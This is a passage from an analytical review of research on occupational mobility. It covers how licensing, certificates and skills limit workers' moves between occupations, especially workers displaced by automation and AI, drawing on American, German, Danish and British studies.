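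Later models have added wages. Böhm, Etheridge and Irastorza-Fadrique (2025), in *The Impact of Labour Demand Shocks When Occupational Labour Supplies Are Heterogeneous*, ask how much employment in an occupation grows when its pay rises. They assume, much as Jackson does, that workers weigh pay against the cost of switching and their own preferences. The cost can be different for every pair of occupations. It follows that the response can be calculated from past moves:

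response of occupation j = θ × (1/τ_j) × Σ τ_i × π_ij × (1 − π_ij)

Here π_ij is the share of workers from occupation i who are in occupation j five years later, and the sum includes those who stay in j. τ is each occupation's share of employment, and θ measures how much workers care about pay. If two occupations are the same size and a fifth of the workers in each move to the other, the part after θ equals 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.32. If only one in twenty moves, it is 0.095. Occupations that few people enter or leave will therefore grow little when their pay rises.

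Böhm and colleagues used German social insurance records of about 600,000 men to calculate how strongly employment in 120 occupations responds to pay. Physicians, dentists, vets and pharmacists had the lowest value, 0.07, and salespeople had 0.60. Multiplying these values by θ, which the simplest estimate puts at about 4, gives the percentage rise in employment when an occupation's pay rises by 1 percent and pay elsewhere stays the same. The rise is about 0.3 percent in the medical group and 2.5 percent among salespeople. Responses were smaller in occupations with more certification and regulation. The model also fits later changes in employment. Between 1985 and 2010, a 1 percent rise in pay was associated with about 3.7 percent more employment in the half of occupations that the model rated as more responsive, and 1.7 percent more in the other half.

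*Automation will continue to displace workers*, a February 2026 summary from MiSoC, a research centre at the University of Essex, sets out what the same economists expect next. They combine job moves from the decade before 2022 with expert ratings of which tasks technology can replace. They expect automation to shift demand towards healthcare and education, where pay will rise but employment will grow only modestly because newcomers need specific qualifications and long training. Displaced workers therefore won't easily fill the vacancies. Manufacturing workers are especially badly placed because the jobs most like theirs are also declining.

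"Healthcare and education" is too broad a label for some purposes, because some jobs in hospitals and schools are much easier to enter than others. In the older German data, nursery teachers and child nurses had the highest responsiveness of all 120 occupations, 0.80, and medical receptionists came next. These figures may not mean much, because the data cover only men who worked full time in West Germany, and very few of them can have been child nurses around 1980.

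The model also projects growth in IT, which can draw people from many technical and business occupations. This projection now looks optimistic because it treats IT as one of the fields that technology affects least, although software developers were among the workers whose exposure rose fastest in IAB's figures.

Fan (2025), in *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies*, combines the two approaches. He maps 306 American occupations by cognitive, manual and interpersonal skill, and assumes that workers who are good at one job tend to be good at others that require similar skills. He then estimates how readily workers switch between occupations from how employment and wages responded to automation between 1980 and 2010. He had ChatGPT rate 19,200 work tasks to identify which occupations are exposed.

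A standard model, which treats all occupations as equally good substitutes for each other, gives an elasticity of 3.12, meaning that a 1 percent rise in one occupation's relative pay raises its relative employment by about 3 percent. When Fan accounts for skills, the elasticity falls to 1.10 between occupations that rely on different kinds of skill. Between occupations that rely on the same kind, it is 4.8 for cognitive work, 4.4 for interpersonal work and 2.1 for manual work. Workers can move easily only to similar jobs, which the same technology tends to affect too. A data analyst, for example, could easily switch to market research, but market research is just as exposed to AI.

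As a result, workers recover only about 20 percent of the relative wage losses from automation by changing occupation, compared with 30 percent in the standard model. If automation cuts an occupation's relative wage by 10 percent, its workers end up about 8 percent worse off instead of 7. This difference is fairly small, and the speed of automation matters more. Since 1985, shifts in employment have absorbed about two-thirds of the change in demand. If AI changed demand on the same scale by 2030, they would at first absorb less than a third.

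Fan argues in a footnote that occupations in Böhm and colleagues' work differ in responsiveness only because their employment shares differ, not because some pairs are closer substitutes. This seems too strong, because their model gives each pair of occupations its own switching cost, and they estimate responsiveness from moves between particular pairs. Their results also agree with Fan's main point that demand tends to fall at the same time in occupations between which workers move easily.

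### Why the maps can't isolate the credential gap

A worker whose skills closely match a job still can't get hired without the required credential. Private detective is one of the concierge's 18 safe destinations, but most American states license the occupation. Like Manning and Aguirre's ratings, the skill maps therefore overstate the options of workers who lack credentials, most of all when the work is similar and only the credential is missing.

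Kanders and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves out some barriers to moving, including the attitudes of employers and recruiters, and they call the results a first step. They recommend that employers in low-risk occupations reconsider their qualification requirements. They also cite American research in which similar scores of skill similarity correlated with how often workers moved between occupations. This supports the use of skill distance in general, but a correlation across all pairs of occupations can hold even if licences block many moves between similar occupations. The OECD says its analysis identifies feasible opportunities and cannot predict moves.

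Models based on past job moves show that few people become physicians in mid-career, but not why. Böhm and colleagues' switching cost combines the effort of learning new tasks and institutional barriers in a single number. When they compared their estimates with German measures of certification and regulation, the more regulated occupations were harder to enter. But occupations with more graduates and more analytical work were also harder to enter, and these are often the same occupations, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from qualification requirements.

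Records of past moves also reflect the rules of the time, so if a state has since dropped a licence or accepted shorter training, the records would understate how many people could now enter. Böhm and colleagues found that their measures changed little between 1975 and 2010, and that using moves from 2000 to 2010 instead gave the same results. This is good evidence that the patterns last, but they may last partly because the requirements have stayed the same. Similarly, Fan attributes the difficulty of moving between different kinds of work to skills, but if licences also kept people out between 1980 and 2010, his estimates include that effect.

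MiSoC recommends both more places on nursing and teaching courses and lower barriers to qualification. More places would help people who lack the skills, while lower barriers would mostly help people who already have them. The low responsiveness of healthcare employment could reflect either a lack of skills or barriers to qualification. To tell these apart, researchers need to compare moves between equally similar occupations where only some of the destinations require a licence or certificate.

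## Career records: who enters licensed and certificated occupations

Many occupations require a licence in some American states but not in others, so researchers can roughly compare entry into the same occupation with and without a licensing requirement, which they can't do with skill maps. Security guards, for example, do much the same work whether or not their state requires a licence. If fewer people become guards in mid-career in the states that require one, a lack of skill is unlikely to be the reason.

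### The same occupation with and without a licence

Jackson used these differences between states. The data on licensing laws came from catalogues published in 2017 and 2022 by the Institute for Justice, a legal group that campaigns against licensing. The data on workers came from the government's monthly household survey, which contacts the same address eight times over 16 months. Jackson compared each person's occupation at the first and last interviews, 15 months apart. The final sample had 12,004 workers in 54 low- and middle-wage occupations between 2015 and 2022.

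In this study, an entrant is someone whose occupation at the last interview differs from the one they had at the first. Entrants made up about 9 percent of workers in occupations that their state didn't license. The share was 2.2 percentage points, or 24 percent, lower in licensed occupations. Allowing for sampling error, the true difference could be from about 0.6 to 3.8 points. Workers in licensed occupations were also 1.2 points less likely to leave, but that difference could be due to chance.

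These estimates compare each occupation with itself in other states and allow for people changing jobs more often in some states than in others. When Jackson compared licensed with unlicensed work without these adjustments, the difference in entry almost disappeared. Adjusting for workers' age, education, family and industry only moved the estimate from 2.3 points to 2.2, so differences between the workers probably explain little of the gap in entry.

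However, states don't choose at random which occupations to license. If they tend to license those that attract many newcomers, perhaps because existing workers ask for protection, the true effect is larger than 2.2 points. Jackson's two stricter comparisons gave 2.5 points among states in the same region and 4.5 points when each state could differ by type of occupation. The best test follows one occupation in one state as the law changes, but the estimate from it was too imprecise to be useful.

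A harder problem is that working where the state requires a licence raised the chance of reporting one by only 1.4 percentage points. A law that hardly changes who holds a licence seems unlikely to keep out a quarter of newcomers. The survey answers may be wrong, since Furth found that many physicians in the same survey appeared to have no licence. Legal definitions may also not match the survey's occupations, or states may not enforce their rules. The direction of Jackson's result is therefore more certain than its size.

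Practical nursing isn't among the 54 occupations, and this method couldn't measure the effect of licensing it because every state does. The 54 include many building trades, as well as bartender, cosmetologist, dental assistant and taxi driver. Hardly anyone in the main sample came from an office job, because Jackson kept only people who worked in one of the 54 occupations at both interviews. When Jackson included people coming from any occupation, the fall in entry was similar, at 1.9 points.

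The fall was 4.4 points in the half of the occupations that fewer states license, compared with 1.4 points in the other half, which could be due to chance. Jackson suggests that customers value a licence more where licensing is common, which raises demand for workers and offsets part of the barrier. By that logic the effect would be smaller still in nursing. But a nursing licence takes a year or more of study, far longer than many licences in the sample, so the pattern may not hold there.

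### Which parts of a licence deter people

Jackson attributes the fall in entry to fees and to minimum age and schooling requirements. An extra $1,000 in fees, at 1999 prices, lowered the share of entrants by 1.8 percentage points. Each extra year of minimum age lowered it by 0.1 points, and each extra grade of required schooling lowered it by 0.2. The number of exams made no clear difference.

The average fee, in states that charge one, is $188, which at Jackson's rate would lower entry by only about 0.3 points. The estimated effects of age and schooling requirements are larger, about 1.8 points for a minimum age of 18 and 2.4 for a twelfth-grade education. But a minimum age of 18 can't keep out many adults who already have a job. Most states that set a minimum also choose these same values, so the estimates can hardly separate the effect of the minimum from that of the rest of the licence.

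The time a licence takes to earn is a more likely cause. In the worked example of a worker deciding whether to retrain, pay lost during training made up most of the cost. Jackson left out the number of days of education and experience that each state requires, reasoning that this measure corresponds less directly to the underlying rules. But expensive licences probably also take longer to earn, and if so, the fee estimate reflects some of that lost time.

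### People who hold licences and people who don't

Kleiner and Xu used workers' own reports of whether they held a licence, and matched licensed workers with unlicensed ones of similar age, sex, marital status and education in occupations that need similar skills. In the 2020 version of their paper, licensed workers were 24 percent less likely to switch occupation over the following year and 3 percent less likely to become unemployed. They were also 24 percent less likely to have just switched in from another occupation.

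This matches Jackson's 24 percent only by coincidence. Kleiner and Xu's 9.6-point fall in entry implies that about 40 percent of comparable unlicensed workers had changed occupation within a year. That is far too many, since Jackson cites an estimate of about 7 percent a year for 2003.

Much of the excess probably comes from coding errors. Survey staff assign each worker an occupation code from a description of the job, and if they code the job again at a later interview, they may choose a different code. Carrillo-Tudela, Darougheh and Visschers (2025), in *Danish Flexicurity and Occupational Mobility*, estimated how often this happens and corrected for it. Among Americans who moved straight from one employer to another, the correction lowered the measured share who also changed occupation from 55 to 36 percent.

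Errors in coding occupations may also inflate the measured effect of a licence. Suppose a coder records a nursing assistant as a nurse. The assistant will report no licence, and when another coder records her job correctly a year later, she will appear to have left nursing. Unlicensed "nurses" will then seem to change occupation far more often than licensed ones, even if nobody has.

Matching also can't remove differences that the surveys don't measure. People who spend a year qualifying for an occupation presumably like it more than the average worker does, and many would stay in it even without a legal requirement. In a later, 2022 version, Kleiner and Xu addressed this by using only the part of licence-holding that licensing policy predicts. Jackson reports the results of that version, which appear in the table beside the others.

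| Estimate | How the study identifies licensed work | Effect on entry | Effect on exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kleiner and Xu, January 2020 | Workers' own reports, with matching | −13.3 points | −12.9 points |
| Kleiner and Xu, later in 2020 | Workers' own reports, with matching | −9.6 points | −9.7 points |
| Kleiner and Xu, 2022 | Workers' own reports, adjusted using licensing policy | −5.1 to −6.6 points | −1.1 to −1.2 points, possibly chance |
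| Jackson, 2023 | State laws | −2.2 points | −1.2 points, possibly chance |

In an even earlier draft, from 2019, the estimated reduction in switching out was 5 percent. The estimates are so sensitive to method that no single percentage deserves much confidence. Still, licensing reduces entry in every row, whereas its effect on exit nearly disappears once the design deals with selection. In the 2025 journal version, licences are still a barrier to entry for people with and without jobs, and a larger one for people with jobs.

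According to the January 2020 slides, workers in licensed occupations were 13.3 points less likely to have come from another job, but only 0.5 points less likely to have come from outside employment. Many of the people who enter from outside employment have just finished qualifying, such as nursing graduates taking their first nursing job. The 0.5-point gap therefore doesn't show that licensing hardly hinders displaced workers, or how easily a clerk who lost her job last month could become a nurse.

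Kleiner and Xu found that people who switched into a licensed occupation had wage growth 5.4 percentage points higher than people who switched into an unlicensed one, worth $1,834 to the average worker. The share of Americans who change occupation each month fell from 3.4 to 2.1 percent over about two decades, and they attribute a modest part of that decline, at least 7.7 percent, to the spread of licensing.

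The sociologist Beth Redbird followed occupations before and after states began to license them. She found that the number of workers rose by more than 7 percent on average after licensing and that wages fell slightly, according to Northwestern University's *New examination of occupational licensing contradicts decades of research*. An occupation can grow while fewer people enter it in mid-career, if more young people train for it before their first job. That would not fully explain the conflict with Kleiner and Soltas, who found that licensing raises wages and reduces employment.

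### Moves between employers and moves out of an occupation

The surveys behind these estimates are small, so the OECD economist Mikkel Hermansen instead used Census Bureau records of almost every job change in the country. His *Occupational licensing and job mobility in the United States* (2019) compares states and industries with more and less licensing. Fewer people changed jobs, or moved into or out of work, where licences covered more workers or had stricter conditions. Hiring of jobless people was also lower where rules barred people with criminal records from getting a licence.

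Hermansen found that limits on entry and renewal requirements were associated with fewer moves between jobs, but that education and training requirements may be associated with more. This seems to conflict with Jackson's result on schooling, perhaps because Hermansen counts every change of employer. A nurse who moves to another hospital counts as mobile in his data, and her training makes that move easier even though it kept others from becoming nurses. Hermansen's column for VoxEU adds that states that license heavily attract far fewer workers from jobs in other states, which often don't share the same licences. These findings are all associations, and states that license heavily may differ in other ways that slow job changes.

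The training required for a licence can also tie people to the occupation afterwards. In *Occupation-Specific Education Requirements and Occupational Silos*, Le and Shah (2026) studied a rule that states adopted at different times in the 1990s and 2000s, requiring Certified Public Accountants to complete 30 more credit hours of study. Some states let candidates fill the hours with any subject, while others required more accounting, so Le and Shah could compare people who faced the same total requirement but different amounts of specialised study.

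The Becker Friedman Institute's *How Licensing Rules Can Trap Workers in Occupational Silos* summarises research in which a typical increase in compulsory accounting credits (one standard deviation) raised the share of accounting jobs in people's later careers by 2 to 3 percentage points, or 5 to 6 percent. It also reduced average earnings by 2 to 5 percent, though the loss shrank over time. Le and Shah found a similar association between required coursework and low mobility in 17 other licensed occupations. A displaced worker who retrains for a narrow licence may therefore find it harder to move again if automation reaches the new occupation too.

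### Effects on workers who never apply for a licence

Licensing can affect pay even in jobs that don't require a licence. The economist Samuel Dodini compared similar workers on either side of state borders, and summarised the work for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Earnings in an occupation were about 8 percent higher on the side that required a licence. But earnings were 1.6 to 2.3 percent lower when the share of licensed workers in occupations with similar skills was 10 percentage points higher. Women, black workers and Hispanic immigrants lost the most.

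Dodini thinks the more likely explanation for the fall in earnings is that employers have more power over workers who have fewer other jobs open to them. For example, a restaurant can pay waiters less if they can't credibly threaten to become barbers. He considers crowding, in which people whom a licence keeps out of one occupation compete for jobs in another, less likely because it should raise employment in the other occupation, and he found that employment fell. Changes in who does each job, such as fewer women and less-educated workers, may account for about a third of the fall in earnings.

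Licensing can lower a displaced clerk's pay even if she never wanted a licensed job. If neither she nor the other applicants for a hotel reception job have a credential for licensed hospital work, the hotel can offer all of them less. The comparison across state borders makes this fairly convincing, though it can't rule out that states with more licensing also differ in other labour laws. Dodini's share of licensed workers also comes from the household survey whose answers on licences are unreliable.

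### German careers

With German records, researchers can study both licences that the law requires and certificates that employers demand by custom. In *No Way Out or No Way In?* (2020), Vicari and Unger used the National Educational Panel, a survey that asks adults for their full job histories. Their sample has 10,821 people born between 1944 and 1986, and 25,964 jobs that began between 1999 and 2017.

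Vicari and Unger classify job changes by occupational group and by status, measured on an international index. Scores in their sample run from about 12 for skilled gardening work to 89 for senior legal work, and a move counts as upward or downward if the score changes by more than 7.7 points. For each occupational group, they also calculate the percentage of occupations that usually require a standardised certificate (66 percent on average), that need a licence (15 percent), and that use skills few other occupations use (72 percent).

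In Vicari and Unger's headline results, licensing in the new occupation raises the chance of an upward move by 38.9 percentage points, lowers the chance of a downward move by the same amount, and lowers the chance of a sideways move by 11.3 points. They describe these as differences between licensed and other occupations. But each figure is the effect per unit of the licensed share, so it compares a group where no occupation needs a licence with one where every occupation does. The highest licensed share in any group is 65 percent. The chance of a downward move also cannot fall by 38.9 points, because only 17 percent of job changes are downward.

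A fairer comparison is between two groups that differ by one standard deviation, which is a typical gap. For licences, that is 18 percentage points. The table multiplies each reported effect by the standard deviation of the characteristic. The results are approximate because the effects may not be linear.

| | Same group, similar status | Sideways to another group | Upward | Downward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
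| Share of all jobs in the sample | 45.6% | 16.0% | 21.3% | 17.2% |
| New group has 18 points more licensing | +2.0 | −2.1 | +7.1 | −7.1 |
| New group has 20 points more standardised certificates | +0.7 | +0.3* | −0.6* | −0.4* |
| New group has 17 points more specific skills | +2.5 | −1.0 | −0.9 | −0.6 |

*Possibly due to chance.

On this scale, licensing still noticeably changes the direction of moves, but it doesn't prevent people from entering licensed occupations. Most people who enter heavily licensed groups from elsewhere move up in status. This is partly because licensed occupations tend to have high status to begin with. Someone who becomes a doctor, at 88.7 on the index, has almost certainly moved from a lower-status occupation. For the same reason, people who leave licensed occupations tend to move down.

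Some upward moves follow an established route. Vicari and Unger give the example of a childcare worker in a kindergarten who becomes a preschool teacher, a licensed occupation in Germany. The two jobs are close, but the move requires a further qualification. They doubt that such a route could be generally recommended to people whose occupations are shrinking. An industrial clerk would have to take a helper's job first to enter nursing this way.

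On average, standardised certificates hardly affect entry into an occupation. But Vicari and Unger found that moves between two occupations that both usually require certificates were very unlikely, while moves where only one of the two does were much more common. This puts displaced skilled workers at a disadvantage, because the occupations most like theirs in level and pay tend to require a certificate they don't hold. Moving to an occupation without such a requirement was easier and often led to a higher position, as when a skilled worker becomes a manager.

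Specific skills reduced entry wherever people came from, and Vicari and Unger conclude that occupations with such skills are the hardest to enter. They think earlier researchers attributed to licensing some of the effect of lacking transferable skills. The table partly supports this, since a typical difference in specific skills keeps about as many people within their old field as a typical difference in licensing does. In Germany, then, a lack of the right skills seems to matter at least as much as a lack of credentials.

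The evidence has several weaknesses. The licensing shares describe whole occupational groups, so a person who takes an unlicensed job in a heavily licensed group counts as entering licensed work. The shares date from 2012, but some of the jobs began as early as 1999. Workers were not randomly assigned to occupations, and ambitious people may both choose licensed occupations and rise faster.

### How closed are labour markets built on certificates?

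Sociologists call a labour market qualification-based if employers fill jobs mainly by matching certificates to occupations. In theory, workers in such a market move easily between firms but seldom between occupations. Denmark relies heavily on apprenticeships, so comparing it with the United States is a reasonable way to test this theory.

Carrillo-Tudela and colleagues compared workers in Denmark and the United States who moved directly from one employer to another between 2011 and 2019, using 209 occupations matched across the two countries. In Denmark, 29 percent of these workers also changed occupation, compared with 36 percent in the United States after correction for coding errors. Danes also change employer less often. As a result, a Danish worker is only 60 to 65 percent as likely as an American to change both employer and occupation in a given month, but about 90 percent as likely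 to change employer and keep the same occupation.

The theory predicts this pattern, but it is weaker than one might expect, because more than a quarter of Danes who change employer still change occupation. Licensing can't explain the gap, since by Hartley and Kleiner's figures it covers only half as large a share of workers in Denmark. Carrillo-Tudela and colleagues also found that the same occupations tend to have high or low mobility in both countries. They infer that the nature of the work shapes the differences between occupations, while national institutions affect the overall level of mobility.

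Danish employers' preference for certificates may be one of those institutions, but wages and unemployment benefits also differ between the countries, and a comparison of two countries can't separate their effects. The comparison also leaves out most displaced workers, because Carrillo-Tudela and colleagues count only people who were employed in two consecutive months in the United States, or who started a new job within two months in Denmark.

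In Germany, certificates do not fully determine which occupations people work in. The economist Dita Eckardt used social security data to compare the occupations people apprenticed in with those they later worked in. *When Training and Work Don't Match*, her summary of the study in Microeconomic Insights, reports that on average 40 percent worked outside their training occupation. The figure was about 19 percent for trained office workers and almost 45 percent for craft workers.

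But workers who lack the certificate still earn less. Eckardt found that workers without training in their occupation earned about 14 percent less than those with it, a loss equal to roughly two years of experience. To separate the effect of training from that of talent, she used changes in vacancies elsewhere that led people to change occupation. When craft firms have few openings, for instance, some people who might have worked there take construction jobs instead. Learning on the job partly closed the gap, but it was still substantial after 20 years. The loss was larger when the new job's tasks were further from the worker's training.

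The pay gap and the 40 percent figure together suggest that many German employers will hire people without the usual certificate but pay them less. Eckardt attributes the lower pay to skills that don't transfer, but her estimate can't fully separate this from employers paying people less simply because they lack the certificate. If skill were the whole explanation, one might expect 20 years of practice to close the gap.

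The findings may not apply to displaced workers. Eckardt concludes that most people leave their training occupation because they learn of better pay elsewhere or discover what they like, and that a lack of jobs matters less. A clerk whose office has closed can't wait for a good alternative. Apprenticeships also rarely lead to licensed work, so the study provides little evidence about occupations such as nursing, where employers can't hire unqualified people at a lower wage.

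### Service quality and safety

These barriers may be justified if they protect customers. In Conversable Economist's *Occupational Licensing US and International* (2026), the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* writes that he likes knowing his nurse, doctor and dentist have had training. He also points out that people who want to prevent harm often support the same licensing law as people already in the occupation who want less competition.

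His example is American medicine, where both motives seem to be at work. Between 1980 and 2025 the population grew by 50 percent and the population over 64 by 140 percent, but first-year places in traditional medical schools grew by only 34 percent. In 2025 there were 2.3 applicants for every place. The country has 2.7 practising doctors per 1,000 people, compared with an OECD average of 3.8. These figures suggest a shortage of training places, which could exist even if all of the training were necessary.

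Reviews have found little evidence that licensing improves services. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *How Does Occupational Licensing Affect U.S. Consumers and Workers?* concludes that studies have yet to establish a definitive link between licensing and better services. The Institute for Justice's *Across Occupations, Research Finds Licensing Benefits Few but Costs Many* concludes that most of the available evidence points to little improvement in quality or safety, but notes that this evidence is sparse compared with research on wages and prices.

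The Institute for Justice has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the studies it lists have mixed results. Its *Appendix C* includes a 1986 study in which licensing rules for estate agents had a positive effect on consumer complaints, a study of New York City teachers that found no effect of certification on pupils' test scores, and a study of dentists that found no effect of regulation on dental health.

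*Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality* examines the extra-study rule for accountants that Le and Shah also studied. The rule reduced the number of people entering the profession. Those who qualified under it earned more, but they were no more likely to be promoted and left public accounting sooner. Le and Shah found no significant change in misconduct cases or exam results where states required more accounting courses. Extra study seems to have raised accountants' pay and specialisation without clearly improving their work.

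Jackson suggests that licensing might not improve quality because fees have no obvious connection with skill, so they deter competent people along with incompetent ones. Minimum schooling is more clearly connected with skill. Kleiner and Soltas, who measure quality by what customers are willing to pay, estimate that licensing reduces the total value that workers and customers get from an occupation by about 12 percent, with workers bearing 70 percent of the loss. The estimate excludes occupations that every state licenses, where Kleiner and Soltas expect licensing to be worth much more.

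Evidence on the benefits of licensing is thinnest for occupations that every state licenses, which include most of the dangerous ones. Doctors, nurses and dentists, for example, have no unlicensed counterparts to compare them with, and it would be indefensible to let untrained people treat patients as an experiment. The study of dentists could only compare stricter rules with looser ones. It found no benefit from the stricter rules, which shows that the extra requirements add little, but not that a dentist with no training would do as well.

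Quality is also harder to measure in occupations where mistakes can cause serious harm. Customers can rate a haircut, but a patient often can't tell whether a complication was the nurse's fault. Serious mistakes are rare, so a study needs a very large number of patients to detect a change in how often they happen. A licence may also prevent harm by letting a regulator remove bad practitioners, and studies that compare only training requirements would miss this.

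The accounting and dentistry results, which are the most relevant to course length, suggest that regulators can sometimes shorten training without harming customers, but neither study involved experienced workers from another occupation. A clerk who has spent years caring for a parent already knows part of what a practical nursing course teaches. Deciding which part she could safely skip would require evidence on how well people like her care for patients after a shorter course.

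## Career records: where workers in automated occupations go

Most people in the licensing studies changed jobs for reasons unrelated to automation, whereas a clerk displaced by automation is leaving a shrinking occupation. To learn how much credentials matter for workers like her, researchers would need to know how far technology had cut demand for each worker's labor, which credentials the worker held, and which job they took next. Only one study described below has data on all three, and it measures credentials very roughly.

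### Moves out of declining occupations

In *AI-Accelerated Occupational Decline and the Mobility Trap*, Song, Brand and colleagues (2026) studied about 24,000 Americans who changed occupation between 2018 and 2024. They included only people whose old occupation was highly exposed to AI, meaning that a language model with software built around it could halve the time needed for more than half of the occupation's tasks.

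They then sorted occupations into growing, stable and declining, using the Bureau of Labor Statistics' ten-year employment forecasts. The minimum forecast growth for a growing occupation ranged from 5 to 11 percent, depending on the edition. The data on job changes come from an annual supplement to the Bureau's household survey, which asks people whether their current job is the same as their longest job of the previous year. Asking directly avoids much of the false mobility that appears when survey staff code the same job twice.

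About 10.1 percent of workers in declining occupations changed occupation within a year, the same share as in stable occupations and slightly more than the 9.5 percent in growing ones. The groups differed more in which occupations people moved to. The table's percentages are calculated from each type of move's share of all moves.

| Old occupation | Moved to growing | Moved to stable | Moved to declining | Odds of declining over growing, adjusted for size |
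|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declining | 28% | 34% | 38% | 5.2 |
| Stable | 29% | 47% | 23% | 3.4 |
| Growing | 50% | 33% | 18% | 1.9 |

In the study's main result, shown in the last column, Song and colleagues describe workers leaving declining occupations as 5.2 times more likely to enter another declining occupation than a growing one. The raw shares are 38 percent and 28 percent, a ratio of only about 1.4. The 5.2 is higher partly because it adjusts for the number of jobs in each occupation. Growing occupations employ roughly twice as many people as declining ones, so they would attract more movers even if people moved at random. Adjusting for size alone would raise the ratio to just under 3. The rest of the difference probably arises because the 5.2 applies to one reference type of worker in 2024, while the raw shares cover all workers.

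Workers who leave stable occupations are also more likely to move into declining occupations than growing ones, by a factor of 3.4 after adjusting for size. They reach growing occupations about as often as workers from declining occupations do (29 percent against 28). Workers from declining occupations more often land in another declining occupation and less often in a stable one. This is a serious problem, since they may have to move again, but it doesn't show that they are shut out of growing occupations more than other workers are.

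The study's other headline figure, that nearly 70 percent moved sideways or down, covers only people who went from one declining occupation to another. Among everyone who left a declining occupation, about 41 percent moved up, compared with 34 percent of those leaving stable occupations and 31 percent of those leaving growing ones. One reason is that declining occupations pay less, about $50,000 a year on average against $71,000 in growing ones, so more of the alternatives pay better. The study counts a move as upward if the new occupation's median pay is at least 5 percent higher, regardless of what the worker earns. The percentages are estimates for white workers aged 35 to 56 whose education ended with high school.

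Workers who went from a declining occupation to a growing one had a 43 percent chance of moving up, compared with 30 percent for those who went to another declining occupation.

It isn't clear how much of this AI caused. Song and colleagues find no simple relationship between exposure and forecast growth. For example, information security analysts and word processors are both highly exposed, but the Bureau expects the first occupation to grow and the second to shrink. They also don't compare highly exposed workers with less exposed ones. Song, Brand and colleagues (2026) studied an earlier period, 2000 to 2020, in *Trapped in Declining Occupations*. They found that workers in declining occupations often moved to other declining ones, and that nearly 60 percent moved down. Only 5 percent of all moves went from a declining occupation to a growing one. Most of that period came before language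 models were useful for office work, so the pattern is at least partly older than AI.

Credential requirements could partly explain why workers move from one shrinking occupation to another. A data entry clerk can become an order clerk, which is also a shrinking occupation, without a new qualification. To become a physical therapist assistant, a growing occupation, the clerk needs an accredited course and usually a licence. But differences in skill would produce the same pattern, because the easiest moves lead to work that the same technology affects, as Fan found. Song and colleagues can't separate the two explanations. They adjust for workers' level of education but report no results by education, and they have no information on licences or certificates.

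### Careers in places with more robots

Automation can also slow the careers of people who keep their jobs. Petrova, Schubert and colleagues (2026) report in *Robotization and occupational mobility*, a study of 16 million résumés, that the chance of moving to a better-paid occupation has fallen sharply since 2000, partly because of industrial robots. UCLA Anderson Review reports that moves to better-paid jobs fell by 6.2 percent and moves to worse-paid jobs rose by 5.9 percent. In areas with a lot of manufacturing, moves to worse-paid jobs rose by 10.2 percent.

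One more robot per 1,000 workers lowers expected lifetime earnings by about 1.5 percent, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Automation Doesn't Just Cut Jobs, It Slows Career Progression*. About a third of that loss comes from workers becoming less likely to move into better-paid work later. Comparing wages before and after a layoff would miss this part, because it also affects workers who were never laid off.

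These averages combine workers with and without credentials. Robots may have removed the mid-level jobs that led to better ones, or they may have left more people competing for the better jobs that need no credential. Either could reduce upward moves, but the remedies would differ.

### British routine workers and their qualifications

*The Route out of the Routine* (Holmes, 2011), an older British study, comes closest to recording all three things. Holmes used a survey that follows people born in a single week of March 1958. He traced their occupations from 1981, when they were 23, to 2004, when they were 46, and divided the years into five periods of four or five years each.

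Holmes counted an occupation as routine if its share of employment fell over these years and its pay and description fitted work that a computer could do. The group includes secretaries, machine operators, drivers and many skilled trades. He estimated how the chance of leaving routine work in each period depended on a person's highest academic and vocational qualifications, experience, sex and race, and on how fast routine jobs were disappearing nationally. Routine occupations lost about a quarter of their share of employment in the late 1980s, the steepest fall, and about 4 percent in the late 1990s, the smallest.

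The table gives the estimated chances for a white man aged 33 to 38 over one period. In each cell, the first number is the estimate with no decline in routine jobs, and the second is the estimate with a 10 percent decline. "School exams" are academic qualifications of the kind people take at 16 or 18.

| Highest qualifications | Stays in routine work | Professional | Managerial | Intermediate | Service |
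|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5% → 92.2% | 0.6% → 0.6% | 1.3% → 1.5% | 1.3% → 1.1% | 1.1% → 1.5% |
| School exams | 91.5% → 89.0% | 0.5% → 0.9% | 3.0% → 3.7% | 2.3% → 2.8% | 1.2% → 1.5% |
| School exams and a higher vocational qualification | 88.1% → 83.2% | 3.1% → 3.8% | 6.8% → 7.6% | 2.5% → 4.4% | 1.0% → 1.1% |
| Degree or similar | 85.7% → 78.4% | 3.5% → 7.6% | 9.4% → 6.5% | 5.6% → 6.1% | 0.5% → 0.9% |

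Holmes estimated each destination separately, so the rows don't add up to exactly 100 percent and small differences mean little, but the broad pattern is clear. The professional, managerial and intermediate groups generally pay better than routine work. A man with no qualifications had about a 3 percent chance of reaching one of them, whether or not routine jobs were disappearing, and a man with a degree had about a 20 percent chance.

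Most of graduates' advantage in moving up existed even when routine jobs were stable. A 10 percent decline in routine jobs raised a graduate's chance of moving up by less than 2 percentage points, although it made moves into the professions more likely and moves into management less likely. Qualifications therefore helped people leave routine work whether or not routine jobs were declining.

The 20 percent figure probably also overstates what a degree would do for a typical routine worker. Graduates who hold routine jobs in their thirties are unusual. They may have taken those jobs while waiting for something better, and other employers may already have wanted them. A machine operator who earned a degree at 35 might do worse than they did.

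Vocational qualifications below the higher level, whether mid-level or basic, made no clear difference to workers' chances of moving up. Holmes calls this surprising, because British policy treated the mid-level certificate as a step to better work. But the data include only the level of each qualification, not its subject. A metalwork certificate does little to help someone become a nurse, and many of these certificates were probably for the routine occupation their holders already worked in.

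Qualifications also gave little protection against moving down. When routine jobs declined, workers at every level of education became more likely to move into service occupations such as shop work and care. The difference between men and women was much larger. Other things equal, women's odds of making this move were about seven times men's.

Experience mattered more than formal qualifications for moving into management. Holmes found that declining routine employment made moves into management more likely for many older workers, and he concludes that displaced routine workers entered management through informal learning at work. But workers with long experience in routine jobs were less likely to leave them. When routine jobs fell by 10 percent, about 16 percent of men aged 28 to 33 who were new to routine work left it within five years, compared with 9 percent of those with five years'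 experience.

AI may now be closing this route for people without degrees. Brookings' *How AI may reshape career pathways to better jobs* examines "gateway" occupations, in which workers have historically built skills and moved on to higher wages. Almost half of the pathways from these jobs to better-paid ones are highly exposed to AI, and the most exposed are in clerical, administrative and customer service work. If those jobs disappear, workers will have fewer ways to gain the experience that helped Holmes's older workers move into management, and formal qualifications may matter more than they did for people born in 1958. This is a forecast based on the jobs' exposure to AI.

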